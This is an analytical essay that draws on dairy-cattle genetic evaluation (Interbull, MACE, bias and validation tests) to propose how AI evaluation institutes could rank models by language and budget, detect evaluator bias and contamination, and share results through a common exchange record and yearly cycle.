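For AI evaluation, language and token budget seem to be better candidates than jurisdiction for defining the conditions under which models are ranked separately. A model receives the prompt, the tools and the budget, but usually no information about which country's institute is testing it. The languages institutes work in also often don't match national borders. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese and Farsi responses in the ten-language exercise, and several countries' institutes would naturally test in English.

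Jurisdiction does matter for scoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that local regulations, institutions and infrastructure affect what counts as harmful, so the same output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. In the Cantonese test, the prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the annotator judged the answers in a Canadian context. One prompt was about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had already expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested anything illegal there.

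If jurisdictions differ only in their scoring rules, evaluators can store a model's outputs and let each jurisdiction score them without running the model again. The exception is when the prompt mentions a place or its laws, because the model may answer differently for another jurisdiction. A new language or a larger budget also requires another run because it changes the outputs.

Tools are harder to classify. Removing one tool hardly mattered when the agent could get the same result with another, but cutting off the internet might matter a great deal. It would be better to describe what an agent can do, such as run programs or search the web, than to list its tools by name. Test format is also a candidate, though it is more a feature of the measurement than of how people use a model.

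Existing data are not enough to determine how much the evaluator matters compared with these conditions. *AI Cartography* attributes to contributors about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings on a public leaderboard, more than to a model's architecture or deployment type. But these contributors are the people who submitted the models, not the bodies that tested them, and the figure also reflects differences in training and documentation.

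A direct test would have two institutes each run the same 60 or so models in two languages. They could then compare the correlation between languages within an institute with the correlation between institutes within a language, after correcting both for unreliability. If the institutes agreed closely in each language but the rankings differed between languages, the results should be grouped by language. The institutes could repeat the test with small and large budgets. They could start with cheap chat tests, because running 60 models on long agent tasks would cost far too much.

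### One ranking or a list for each condition

A single ranking is enough to choose a model when conditions change only the spread of scores. Anyone choosing between the two models in Japan's test would pick Model 2 for either language. But a Japanese bank couldn't learn from the ranking that a third of injection attempts still succeed against the better model. If its decision depends on a fixed limit, the bank needs the score in its own conditions, even if the order never changes.

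When the order changes, a ranking for the user's own conditions is better in principle, but it may rest on too little evidence. Suppose a company wants the best of ten models for a Japanese service, and true ability in Japanese correlates at 0.85 with ability on a very precise global ranking. If the company knew each model's true ability in Japanese, it could expect to pick one about 1.54 standard deviations above average. Picking the top model on the global ranking would give 1.31, and picking by a short Japanese test with a reliability of 0.5 would give 1.09. The Japanese test would need a reliability above 0.72 to be the better guide on its own. Combining the two, as MACE does, would be better than using either alone.

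Some decisions still need a single ranking, such as when a multinational company will use one model everywhere. The company should weight the conditions by how much it expects to use the model in each, and publish or at least record the weights. An equal average over ten languages would give Telugu as much influence as English, which may be right for a public body concerned with fairness but wrong for a firm with few Telugu-speaking customers.

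For dangerous capabilities and safeguards, a government institute should keep a separate result for each condition and base its decision on the worst one rather than the average, because an attacker can choose the conditions. If Model 1 resists most prompt injections in English but not in Japanese, an attacker will use Japanese.

Judging a model by its worst result, however, makes it look worse than it is, because chance partly determines which condition comes last. With 156 tasks per language, each pass rate in the agent exercise has a standard error of up to 4 points. Even if a model were equally safe in all nine languages, its lowest score would be about 6 points below its true pass rate on average. The institute should retest the worst condition with new items and use the new result to judge how serious the weakness is.

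## Checking what each evaluator submits

If a country rates every bull 50 kg too high, MACE corrects the error by treating it as part of that country's base, so no bull gains. But an error that favours some bulls over others spreads to every country's list. The same would happen in AI evaluation. In the earlier example with two evaluators, A's result had a weight of 0.57 in the estimate for B's conditions. If A overrated its own country's models by half a standard deviation, those models would gain almost 0.3 standard deviations on B's scale too, or almost 0.4 if B hadn't tested them.

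Errors that grow over time are especially dangerous. Milk yield rises from year to year because both breeding and farming improve, and a national evaluation has to estimate how much of the rise comes from each. If a country overstates genetic improvement by 10 kg a year, after five years its new bulls look 50 kg better than they should relative to the older bulls that link it to other countries. MACE passes most of that error on to the other countries, and some of it to the bulls' relatives. Milia, Campos and Macedo warn in *Towards standardized LR protocols for international beef cattle genetic evaluations* that one country's biased model compromises the entire evaluation.

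A country that exports semen gains from such an error, because foreign farmers buy from the top of the list, where small differences decide the order. The error needn't be deliberate, since people have less reason to look for a mistake that helps sales than for one that hurts them. AI developers are in the same position when they score the models they sell. ICAR therefore treats freedom from bias as the most important criterion for international evaluation, although it lets countries accept a little bias in their domestic evaluations if this makes predictions less erratic.

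### Five tests of a national evaluation

Interbull has five tests for bias. The first three, which researchers proposed in 1995, check for false genetic trends. Palucci and Dürr describe them in *Trend validation procedures applied by Interbull*.

Test I compares the genetic trend based on first lactations with the trend based on all lactations. Cows give more milk as they mature, so evaluations correct for age. The newest bulls' daughters have had only one lactation, while older bulls' daughters have had several. If the age correction is too strong, older bulls look worse than they are, and the country's herd seems to be improving faster than it is. The trend from first lactations wouldn't be affected, so the two trends would differ.

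Test II compares each bull's daughters across calving years. A bull's genes don't change, so after the usual corrections, his daughters who calved in 2025 should do about as well as those who calved in 2015. If the later daughters look better, some of the effect of better farming has probably been attributed to genes. ICAR's *Section 25* adapts this test for beef cattle and sets a limit of 1% of a genetic standard deviation per year. A country just inside that limit could build up an error of nearly a tenth of a genetic standard deviation in ten years.

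Test III compares a country's official scores with those from four years earlier. Data from new daughters should raise some bulls' scores and lower others', leaving the average about the same. If most scores fall, the earlier scores were too high, perhaps because farmers took special care of the first daughters.

The fourth test checks the spread of scores. A bull differs from the average of his parents because he inherits a random half of each parent's genes, a process breeders call Mendelian sampling. The variance of these differences should stay about the same from one birth year to the next. An evaluation can get the averages right and still fail this test. If the spread among recent bulls is 10% too wide, an average bull's score doesn't change, but a bull three standard deviations above average gains another 0.3 standard deviations.

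The fifth test is for genomic evaluations. The country leaves out data after a recent date, predicts the merit of bulls that had no daughters by then, and compares the predictions with how their daughters later performed. If it predicted that one bull would be 10 kg better than another, the actual difference should be about 10 kg on average.

Milia and colleagues tried a similar comparison on beef cattle. They calculated breeding values from records up to 2018 or 2019, then again from records up to 2023. The averages mostly matched, but the early values often exaggerated the differences between bulls. For carcass shape in one country's Charolais cattle, an early difference of 10 units shrank to about 7. In another country, only three Charolais bulls had gained enough offspring for one version of the test, too few to show anything.

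Astruc, Baloche and Barillet (2014), in *Genomic evaluation validation test proposed by Interbull is necessary but not sufficient*, object that the genomic test doesn't check the genetic trend. A country could rank the bulls within each birth year correctly, overstate how much each year's bulls improve on the last, and still pass.

### Passing, failing and testing again

A country must submit test results when it joins the evaluation for a breed or trait, when it makes major changes to its methods, and when more than two years have passed since its last validation (Palucci, Haugaard and Macedo, 2023, *Interbull new services*). Interbull accepts data from a new or revised national evaluation only if the results are favourable, so a country that fails has to fix its evaluation before the new scores can count abroad. Countries can try out changes beforehand in two confidential test runs a year.

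Countries change their methods often. Between 2000 and 2013, they ran 302 validations across 31 Holstein populations, not counting the routine two-year renewals. Almost a third were for traits a country was submitting for the first time. Another 56 followed adjustments to the statistical model, and 49 followed new rules for editing data.

Passing doesn't mean the same thing for every country. Interbull encourages countries to use all three trend tests, but only 11% of these validations did, and 41% used Test III alone. Some traits don't suit the other tests. For example, the methods countries use to evaluate how long cows survive often don't separate first lactations from later ones. Small populations may also have too few bulls for a clear result, so the revised software for the genomic test reports how likely the test was to detect a problem.

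All five tests compare a country's evaluation with its own data, so they can't show whether its bulls are overrated relative to another country's. ICAR recommends investigating when the genetic correlation between two countries is below 0.60, but a correlation wouldn't reveal that one country's bulls all score too high.

### Comparing full brothers in different countries

Full brothers have the same parents, so their expected merit is the same. One may turn out better than another, but over hundreds of families, the brothers tested in Germany should be as good on average as those tested in the United States. *Investigation of Country Bias in International Genetic Evaluations Using Full-Brother Information* (Powell, Sanders and Norman, 2008) used this expectation to look for bias in Interbull's May 2005 Holstein results.

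The study included only bulls whose daughters were all in one country, and treated that country as the bull's home even if he was born elsewhere. This left 24,611 bulls from 10,148 families and 18 countries. In 3,600 of the families, the brothers had different home countries. A statistical model estimated an effect for each family and each home country. In 95% of families, the brothers were born in the same calendar year or one year apart, so most brothers had daughters producing milk at about the same time.

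These are the countries whose bulls differed significantly from their American brothers in milk yield:

| Home country | Difference from American brothers, kg of milk |
|---|---|
| Australia | +137 |
| Great Britain | +109 |
| Germany | +95 |
| Japan | +87 |
| Spain | +84 |
| France | +51 |
| Italy | −70 |

Swedish bulls had an even larger disadvantage than Italian ones, at −104 kg, but there were only 58 of them and chance could explain it. The pattern was almost the same on the scales of nine other countries, so it didn't come from converting scores to the American scale.

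Countries that bred their bulls from local cows, as exporters do, tended to be at a disadvantage, so the pattern doesn't suggest that exporters were inflating their own bulls' ratings. In the United States, 95% of the bulls had American mothers, while in Australia, Great Britain and Japan almost all had foreign ones.

Powell and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Countries may differ in how they score a bull's foreign parents, or Interbull's estimates of the spread of merit may have been too high for some countries and too low for others. Interbull's trend tests already applied to the national evaluations, so either the tests missed the problem or it arose when Interbull combined the scores.

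The effect on breeding may have been small, since earlier studies had found that Interbull's scores predicted bulls' later American, Australian and French scores well. But the results could still matter to sellers. Australian bulls had an average advantage of 207 kg over their Italian brothers, and a buyer comparing two brothers would have had no reason to suspect it.

AI evaluators could run a cleaner version of this study with far fewer models, because copies of the same open weights are identical, whereas full brothers have equal genetic merit only on average.

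### Bulls selected on DNA

The next source of bias was an improvement in breeding. Since about 2009, breeders have been able to test the DNA of several young brothers and use only the most promising ones. Before that, they had no good way to tell which brother had inherited the better genes, so the bulls they tested were close to a random sample of their families. Conventional evaluations still assume this, so they put a son's merit at his parents' average unless his daughters' records show otherwise.

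Suppose ten full brothers have average parents, and a DNA test explains half of the variance in merit between them. The brother with the best DNA result will on average be 0.77 genetic standard deviations better than his parents. A conventional evaluation pulls his score toward theirs, so if heritability is 0.30 and the parents' merit is known exactly, he will score about 0.42 standard deviations too low with 20 daughters and 0.15 too low with 100. His daughters' good results may also make their farms look better than they are.

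The simulation in *Accounting for genomic pre-selection in national BLUP evaluations in dairy cattle* produced errors of similar size. Selected bulls scored 0.16 to 0.34 genetic standard deviations too low, with the largest error when breeders kept only the top 10% and the DNA test was more informative. Adding artificial records to represent the DNA information reduced the error to between 0.01 and 0.10. These national errors carry over into MACE. Patry, Jorjani and Ducrocq (2011) studied this problem in *Implementation of genomic selection at national level* by simulating three countries.

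ICAR wants countries to keep DNA information out of the scores they send to MACE, even though this leaves the preselection bias in those scores. Countries use MACE results as data for their own genomic evaluations, so if the scores they sent included DNA information, the same DNA evidence would count again in each round. ICAR warns that the resulting bias would grow exponentially.

Interbull set up a working group in 2018 to develop a revised method, GPS-MACE (GPS stands for genomic preselection). It estimates how far each year's bulls are above their parents on average and adds that difference back to their breeding values. In the example, if all the bulls born that year had gone through similar selection, the method would pull the selected brother's score toward 0.77 instead of 0.

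Correcting the average may not be enough, because selection also makes the remaining bulls more alike. Strandén and Mäntysaari (2023), in *Pre-selection approaches or some models with Mendelian sampling terms*, propose measuring the spread within groups of bulls, adjusting the model to match and repeating the calculation. They ran a rewritten version of ordinary MACE on 31,578 bulls from three countries and got the same breeding values as before. This shows that the new arithmetic works, but they had not yet tested the correction itself.

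Interbull planned a first pilot of GPS-MACE for late 2024, but it is unclear whether the method had entered routine use by 2026. CDCB still called the international results it received in December 2025 MACE evaluations, though that name could also refer to a revised version.

AI developers also select among model versions before release, but the bias usually goes the other way. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on one benchmark, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be almost 4 points too high on average, and the developer will probably release and advertise that version. Testing the chosen version again on questions that weren't used to choose it corrects this bias.

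### Three tests behind the DeepSeek dispute

The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much an AI model's standing can depend on which tests evaluators use. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

Most of this difference can be traced to three of CAISI's nine benchmarks. These are averages of its published percentages, with equal weight for each domain and for each benchmark within it, as in CAISI's overall score:

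| Benchmarks included | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 63 | 71 | 8 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 71 | 75 | 4 |
| Also without CTF-Archive-Diamond | 84 | 85 | 1 |

On the other six tests, V4 Pro is about as good as Opus 4.6, which is consistent with DeepSeek's figures. CAISI's longer estimate depends on the tests of hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs in another language.

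Chance plays only a small part. V4 Pro and GPT-5 had similar scores on CAISI's overall scale, and Opus 4.6, released about six months after GPT-5, scored 199 points higher. At that rate of roughly 33 points a month, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points equals less than a month of progress.

There are several possible objections to CAISI's estimate:

- CAISI is an American government body comparing American models with a Chinese one, so it has a possible national interest in the result, much like a country that scores its own bulls. Its main safeguard is that it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. But a suite can favour one side even if nobody has seen the results yet.
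- One of CAISI's charts compares the models only on benchmarks where V4 Pro was behind. The overall estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses the whole suite.
- CAISI built two of the three decisive benchmarks itself. When it published the results, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the tasks were fair.
- The single abstract reasoning benchmark counts for a fifth of the total. Somebody choosing a model to write software might reasonably give it less weight.
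- A plain agent and a fixed token budget may suit some models better than others. CAISI kept these the same for every model and used DeepSeek's recommended settings, which makes the comparison consistent but doesn't show what each model could do with a better set-up.

Later estimates suggest that the gap depends on the subject. The UK institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 covers only cyber tasks. In CAISI's comparison with American models, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind overall and about five months behind in hacking, counting back from July 2026. Neither estimate contradicts CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro, but a single number of months doesn't mean much without the list of tests used to estimate it.

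### Selective reporting, contamination or different tests

A developer's scores can look better than an independent evaluator's even when both ran the model correctly. The developer may have run many tests and published only the flattering ones (selective reporting). The model may have trained on the test questions or their answers (contamination). Or the two parties may honestly have measured different things.

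Reproducing a published score can't rule out memorised answers or selective reporting. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, so that figure was accurate. But a model that had memorised the answers would score just as well for CAISI as for DeepSeek, and the check wouldn't reveal any results that DeepSeek might have left out.

To find selective reporting, an evaluator needs to know which tests the developer ran. DeepSeek didn't report results on PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, but neither set is public, so the omission isn't evidence that DeepSeek hid anything. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had always reported its results on a public benchmark and then stopped when a new model did badly on it.

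Contamination should raise a model's scores on public questions but not on private ones. The published figures allow a rough check in software:

| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |

V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini grew from 1 point to 3 on the private test, whereas it should have shrunk if V4 Pro had gained more from contamination. But V4 Pro fell further behind Opus 4.6, from 5 points to 16. With so few numbers, that could be because V4 Pro gained more from contamination than Opus 4.6 did, or because the two tests measure different skills and Opus 4.6 is better at rewriting programs.

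The hacking result also suggests that contamination isn't the whole explanation. CAISI took the challenges for CTF-Archive-Diamond from an existing platform and doesn't list the benchmark among its uncontaminated ones. V4 Pro still scored 14 points below Opus 4.6 on it, nearly as large a gap as on the two private tests. It seems most likely that V4 Pro is weaker at certain hard tasks that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks didn't cover. We can't tell from the scores whether DeepSeek chose those benchmarks for that reason.

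A better contamination check would use public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. Even then, small effects would be hard to detect. With 200 questions in each set and a model that gets about 75% right, chance alone could produce an 8-point gap between the public and private scores. Comparing this gap with other models' gaps would help show whether the private questions are just harder, but wouldn't reveal contamination that affects all the models equally.

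### Checks for AI evaluators

Blind retests of anchor models would be the closest equivalent of the full-brother study. An organiser would host the same open-weight models for several institutes under code names and compare the scores. The code names matter because an institute that expects a model to do well may search harder for errors when the model scores badly. The organiser could also give an institute the same model twice under different names, to show how much its scores vary by chance.

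To look for national bias, the organiser would compare how each institute scores home and foreign models. Suppose the difference between an institute's score and the other institutes' average varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 4 points, for ordinary reasons such as the institute's choice of tools. Even with 15 home and 15 foreign models, the organiser would have only about an even chance of detecting a home advantage of 3 points.

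Blind retests would miss errors that all the institutes share. They would also miss contamination if the institutes used the same public questions, because the model would have the same unfair advantage at each one. Institutes might also recognise a model from its style or by asking for its name.

To address selective reporting, an evaluator would record the benchmarks, their versions, the weights, the token budgets and the scoring rules before seeing any results, and promise to publish every result. If developers might train for the listed tests, the evaluator could deposit the list with a third party and reveal it later. Developers could make the same commitment for their own reports before they finish training a model.

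Commitment wouldn't prevent anyone from choosing a favourable suite in the first place, or stop a developer from testing many versions privately and submitting only the best. With a rigid list, an evaluator who discovers a broken test would also have to choose between keeping the promise and reporting a sensible score. It would be best to allow changes in such cases but publish the results with and without them.

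Drift tests, which retest unchanged anchor models on the same questions, would serve the same purpose as Test II. If repeated runs give scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single anchor would have to move by about 5.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, but the average of five anchors would have to move by only about 2.5. If all five move together, the likely cause is a change in the evaluator's protocol, such as an update to the AI model that grades the answers. If only one moves, the evaluator should check how that model is being served.

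A drift test can't find a fault that was there from the start. It also can't detect leaked questions, because new leaks don't affect an old model whose training is finished. Old anchors also may not use the features that matter for new models. For example, if a change to the agent's tools affects only tasks that the anchors always fail, their scores won't move.

The other dairy tests have rougher counterparts:

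| Dairy test | AI counterpart | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| First lactations against all lactations | Measure progress between model generations on old public questions and on new ones, and compare the two trends | Contamination that raises every generation's scores equally |
| Change in successive scores | Retest models on new questions some months later, and check that scores don't fall on average | Faults that the old and new questions share |
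| Consistency of genetic variance | Check that the anchor models stay equally far apart | Errors that move all the scores by the same amount |
| Genomic test | Where an evaluator estimated a score from part of a test, run the rest and compare | Faults in the tasks themselves |

CAISI could apply the last of these to V4 Pro's hacking score, which it estimated from only some of the challenges. That benchmark accounts for more than a third of the gap with Opus 4.6 in the averages above, so it would be worth running in full.

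Interbull's two-year limit would be too long for AI, because several generations of models can appear in that time. Evaluators should repeat the drift test before each new set of results, and the other checks at least once a year or whenever they change their protocol. If an evaluator fails a check, a joint comparison could leave out its new scores until the evaluator finds the cause, and keep using the scores from its last protocol that passed.

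## Organising the exchange between labs and countries

Somebody has to run these checks, keep the list of anchor models and decide when an evaluator that failed a check can return. Dairy breeders leave this work to the Interbull Centre, a small office at a Swedish university. AI evaluators have a network of institutes, some guidance and several new databases, but no office that does the same job.

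### How Interbull is run

In 2016 the Interbull Centre had nine staff and a turnover of 11 million Swedish kronor, about $1.3 million at the time (Interbull Centre, 2017). National evaluation bodies sent it 12.2 million breeding values for MACE that year, of which 6.5 million qualified for the calculation. It sent back about 110 million, because a bull with daughters in one country also gets values on other countries' scales.

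National bodies keep their cow records and choose their own statistical methods, but follow common rules about what they submit. ICAR wants every animal to have one identity for life, made up of codes for breed, country of birth and sex, and a 12-character registration number. Other countries use the same identity, and nobody may give it to another animal. A country that has to re-register an animal files a record linking the old identity to the new one. Countries also describe their methods on standard forms, and ICAR encourages them to announce planned changes well in advance.

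Besides the validation tests for bias, the Centre runs a program called Verify on every submission, which compares the new values with the country's previous ones and checks their spread. Countries can get a copy of the program and look for mistakes before they submit.

New methods go through a test run before they can affect published scores. In Interbeef, the sister service for beef cattle, a research project comes first, then a test run, then a routine run (Hjerpe, 2016). Test results are unofficial. Under ICAR's *Interbeef Service Calendar* (2016), technical representatives of all the countries review them, and changes usually take effect within six months. A second test run takes place in the autumn if a new organisation wants to join. Carcass traits followed roughly this path in 2023, with a test run in April and the first routine run in October.

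The users pay for the service. For example, under Interbull Centre's *GenoEx-PSE Service Agreement* (2016), organisations that exchange DNA data to check animals' parentage agree to a code of practice and an annual fee, which can change from year to year.

A steering committee sets the Centre's strategy and budget. Under ICAR's *Interbull Terms of Reference* (2023), Europe has six of the nine seats and the Americas have two. Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, South Africa and Israel share the last one. The committee meets in private, and the Centre's director attends only as an adviser. Each year the Centre has to give its users a plan in January and a report on its activities and finances.

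The Centre also has a legal role as the European Union's reference body for cattle breeding, which it has held since 1996. Its duties include documenting national methods and helping countries compare their results. The European Commission later held a public call for a new reference centre, and its selection board found that the Centre met the requirements. In 2022 the Centre began offering to validate the evaluations of any European breeding organisation, even one that does not take part in Interbull, as Palucci and colleagues describe.

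Each country decides whether Interbull's results are official there, but methods have still become more alike. Countries used to measure cow fertility by whether a cow returned for another insemination within 28, 56 or 90 days. Using 56 days is now very common, and the Interbull Centre attributes this to the correlations it estimated between countries. Publishing the correlations between AI evaluators might also make their methods more alike, without anyone needing the power to impose a protocol.

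### Three levels of sharing

ICAR's *Genetic Services* separately lists services through which cattle breeders share data at three levels of detail. For MACE, countries send summary scores for each bull. For InterGenomics, they pool genotypes (readings from animals' DNA tests), because small populations have too few tested bulls for good predictions on their own. For Interbeef, they pool raw performance records, such as calves' weights at weaning, and the Centre analyses them all with one model.

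| Shared in cattle breeding | Closest AI counterpart | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary scores (MACE) | Published scores | Cheap, and evaluators can keep their tests secret | Developers can tune models to the score |
| Genotypes (InterGenomics) | Results for each item | The centre can calculate weights and find shared errors | Developers can learn which items to train on |
| Raw records (Interbeef) | Stored outputs and test items | Everyone can use the same scoring and questions | Leaked questions and hazardous content |

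The analogy is weakest between genotypes and item-level results, because a genotype describes the animal itself, while item-level results describe how a model performed. Still, an owner who shares either one gives away much more than a score. Test items are also an imperfect match for raw records, because a test question loses its value once developers have trained on it, while a cow's weight record can be reused.

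Even summary scores can reveal sensitive information. If a public score shows that an open-weight model is unusually good at hacking, attackers learn which model to download. A developer that can submit many versions of a model to a secret test can keep whichever changes raise the score, without seeing a question. Limiting submissions would reduce this problem.

The risk of sharing item-level results depends on what the file contains. Passes and failures under coded labels reveal little to an outsider, but full answers are riskier because a correct answer on a test about weapons is itself dangerous. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's service, the developer may be able to see the questions. If it can match them to the item-level results, even coded ones, it will know which questions its model got wrong. Evaluators should therefore share these results with each other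 but not automatically with the developer.

Sharing the test items themselves increases the risk of a leak with each institute that holds a copy. If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking the test in a given year, a single institute would probably keep it secret for decades. With ten institutes, the chance of a leak is about 18% in one year and 45% over three.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (published by its parent department, ISED), favours openness except for hazardous datasets, methods of attacking models, and questions that might end up in training data. It distinguishes between developers, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the public. Developers may need details of weaknesses to fix them, which is a good reason to share failed safeguard tests with a developer, provided that the evaluator then replaces those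 tests.

When evaluators can't release a dataset, the institute suggests explaining how they built and validated it, perhaps with some artificial examples. It also warns that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to prevent contamination, because developers can use the released ones to generate similar training material.

Labs and countries may be able to get most of the benefit without the riskiest kind of sharing. In VanRaden and Sullivan's simulation, combining national results improved reliability about as much as pooling all the DNA data. An AI exchange could begin with summary scores and coded results for each test item, and share the items themselves only where they are harmless and easy to replace.

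### What the AI institutes have built

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by the UK institute, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul with people from industry and civil society, alongside a machine learning conference. Several members published their own advice in addition to the Network's guidance, including Singapore's on testing whole AI systems and France's on what to prioritise when money and time are short. According to AISI, the Network will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

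So far the Network is closer to Interbull's annual meetings than to the Interbull Centre. Its members agree on good practice and run joint exercises, but they have no routine service that collects their scores and returns comparable ones.

Two members, UK AISI and CAISI, have shown that a smaller arrangement can work quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their joint assessment a week later, before the planned release of the model's weights. Besides the hacking scores, they reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2.

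The assessment gives one set of results for both institutes, so it can't show how closely their scores agree. If each institute had also run a few of the same tasks separately and they had published both sets of scores, Kimi K3 could have served as an anchor model. Institutes can revise an assessment, as these two did with this one in August, so an exchange needs version numbers for results as well as for models.

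NIST (2026) takes a different approach in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which brings models to secret data instead of sending the data out. An organisation submits a suitable dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. The tests use data on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones, but it hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

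This approach suits tests that would lose their value if they leaked. But either the developer has to trust the host with its model, or the host has to send questions to the developer's servers, where they are no longer secret. NIST promises to protect submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't classified. Institutes with classified tests would need another host, and some governments and developers may not want to hand their tests or models to an American agency.

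### A shared format for results

An exchange also needs a shared file format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models by May 2026. The sources used 31 different formats, and the project provides programs that convert the common ones.

Each record lists who ran the test and whether they also developed the model, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A separate file can hold the result for every item. If a setting is unknown, contributors leave it blank instead of assuming a default. Contributors can't change a record once the database has accepted it, so they correct mistakes through a separate process. If two sources report different results for a model, the database keeps both.

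Recording what a score means is important because programs can calculate the same measure differently. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs calculate it per token and others per word. Per token, the older model OPT-6.7B scores about twice as high as Llama-2-7B (10.9 against 5.5), but per word it scores only 1.4 times as high (12.3 against 8.8). A reader who doesn't know which figure a report uses could misjudge the gap between the models.

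A test's name doesn't always identify its questions. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared the results with the official ones. On one test, the rerun used entirely different questions from the official run, even though both followed the same procedure, because a software change had reordered the data. Evaluators should therefore label each question, which would also show how many questions two evaluators share.

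The database checks that each record is complete and in the right format. An exchange would also need the drift tests on anchor models.

### What public reports leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101,843 results for 5,816 models, drawn from the Every Eval Ever data and other sources. Its tool shows what information is missing from each result, such as the temperature setting, and whether anyone other than the developer has reported a score.

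They found that 96.5% of results, counted by model, test and metric, lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing for 95.6%. For agent results, the researchers also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits, and none included them. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 combinations of model and test. In these cases, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers none. Some of the missing details may be in PDFs that never reached the database, so these figures reflect what is easy to find and may understate what developers have disclosed.

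Of the 49,865 combinations of model and test, 98.2% had a result from only one party. That leaves only about 900 combinations, spread over hundreds of tests, that could link evaluators.

When several organisations reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that two reports of the same test are interchangeable. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, though, so these differences don't show that half of all results are wrong.

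### Legal and voluntary demands

Cattle breeders had a commercial reason to compare scores, and EU law later gave the Interbull Centre a formal role in doing so. Several rules now call for AI evaluations, but they deal less with making the results comparable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models for severe risks and, generally, to bring in independent evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. One sign of this is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. That comparison is fair only if the evaluators used the same protocol or know how to convert the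 scores.

Outside evaluation alone won't make results comparable. If each company hires a different evaluator, the evaluators' findings will be as hard to compare as scores from different labs. Asking every outside evaluator to test the same few anchor models would help at fairly low cost.

In August 2026, the US government also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but other evaluators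 need to know at least the metrics before they can compare their results with the framework's.

### A minimum exchange record

For a joint calculation, each result would need a short record with the following parts. The full settings could stay in a protocol description that many records share.

| Part of the record | Contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Unique number, date, and whether the result is provisional, official, corrected or withdrawn | Everyone |
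| Model | Developer, exact version, who served it, and a digital fingerprint of the weights if they are open | Everyone |
| Evaluator | Name, relationship with the developer, and who paid | Everyone |
| Protocol | Number of a stored description of the prompts, tools, budget and scoring | Everyone, except for hazardous details |
| Test | Name, version and number of items | Everyone |
| Total result | Score, number of attempts, and standard error with an explanation of what it covers | Everyone, unless the score itself is dangerous to publish |
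| Item results | Successes and attempts under coded labels, with items grouped by source | The centre and other evaluators |
| Anchors | Numbers of the anchor results obtained under the same protocol | Everyone |

Most of this information has a place in the Every Eval Ever format, which also has a field for additional details.

Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and their tool groups such names together. That helps readers search, but a joint calculation should use stricter matching, because a dated name refers to one version, whereas a general name can refer to different versions over time. If an evaluator doesn't know which version it tested, it should note this in the record, and the centre shouldn't use that result as an anchor.

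Coded labels can reveal which questions are in a test. If an evaluator calculates each label from the text of the question alone, identical questions will get the same label at every institute, but anyone who guesses a question can calculate its label and check whether it is in the test. The institutes can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation.

### A yearly cycle

Interbull publishes routine results in April, August and December. A similar schedule for AI would leave a new model waiting two months on average, and up to four, for its first comparable score. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week. It would be better to add new models every month and reserve the slower work of changing the statistics for once a year:

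| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| January | The centre publishes its plan, its fees and the list of anchor models |
| February and March | Evaluators retest the anchors and propose changes to their protocols |
| April | The centre holds a test run, re-estimates the correlations and tries out new evaluators |
| May | Technical staff from all the evaluators review the unofficial results |
| June | Approved changes take effect |
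| Every month | The centre adds new models, and evaluators check the results confidentially for a few days before publication |
| October | The centre holds a second test run if an evaluator wants to join |
| November and December | The committee replaces outdated anchors and approves next year's plan |

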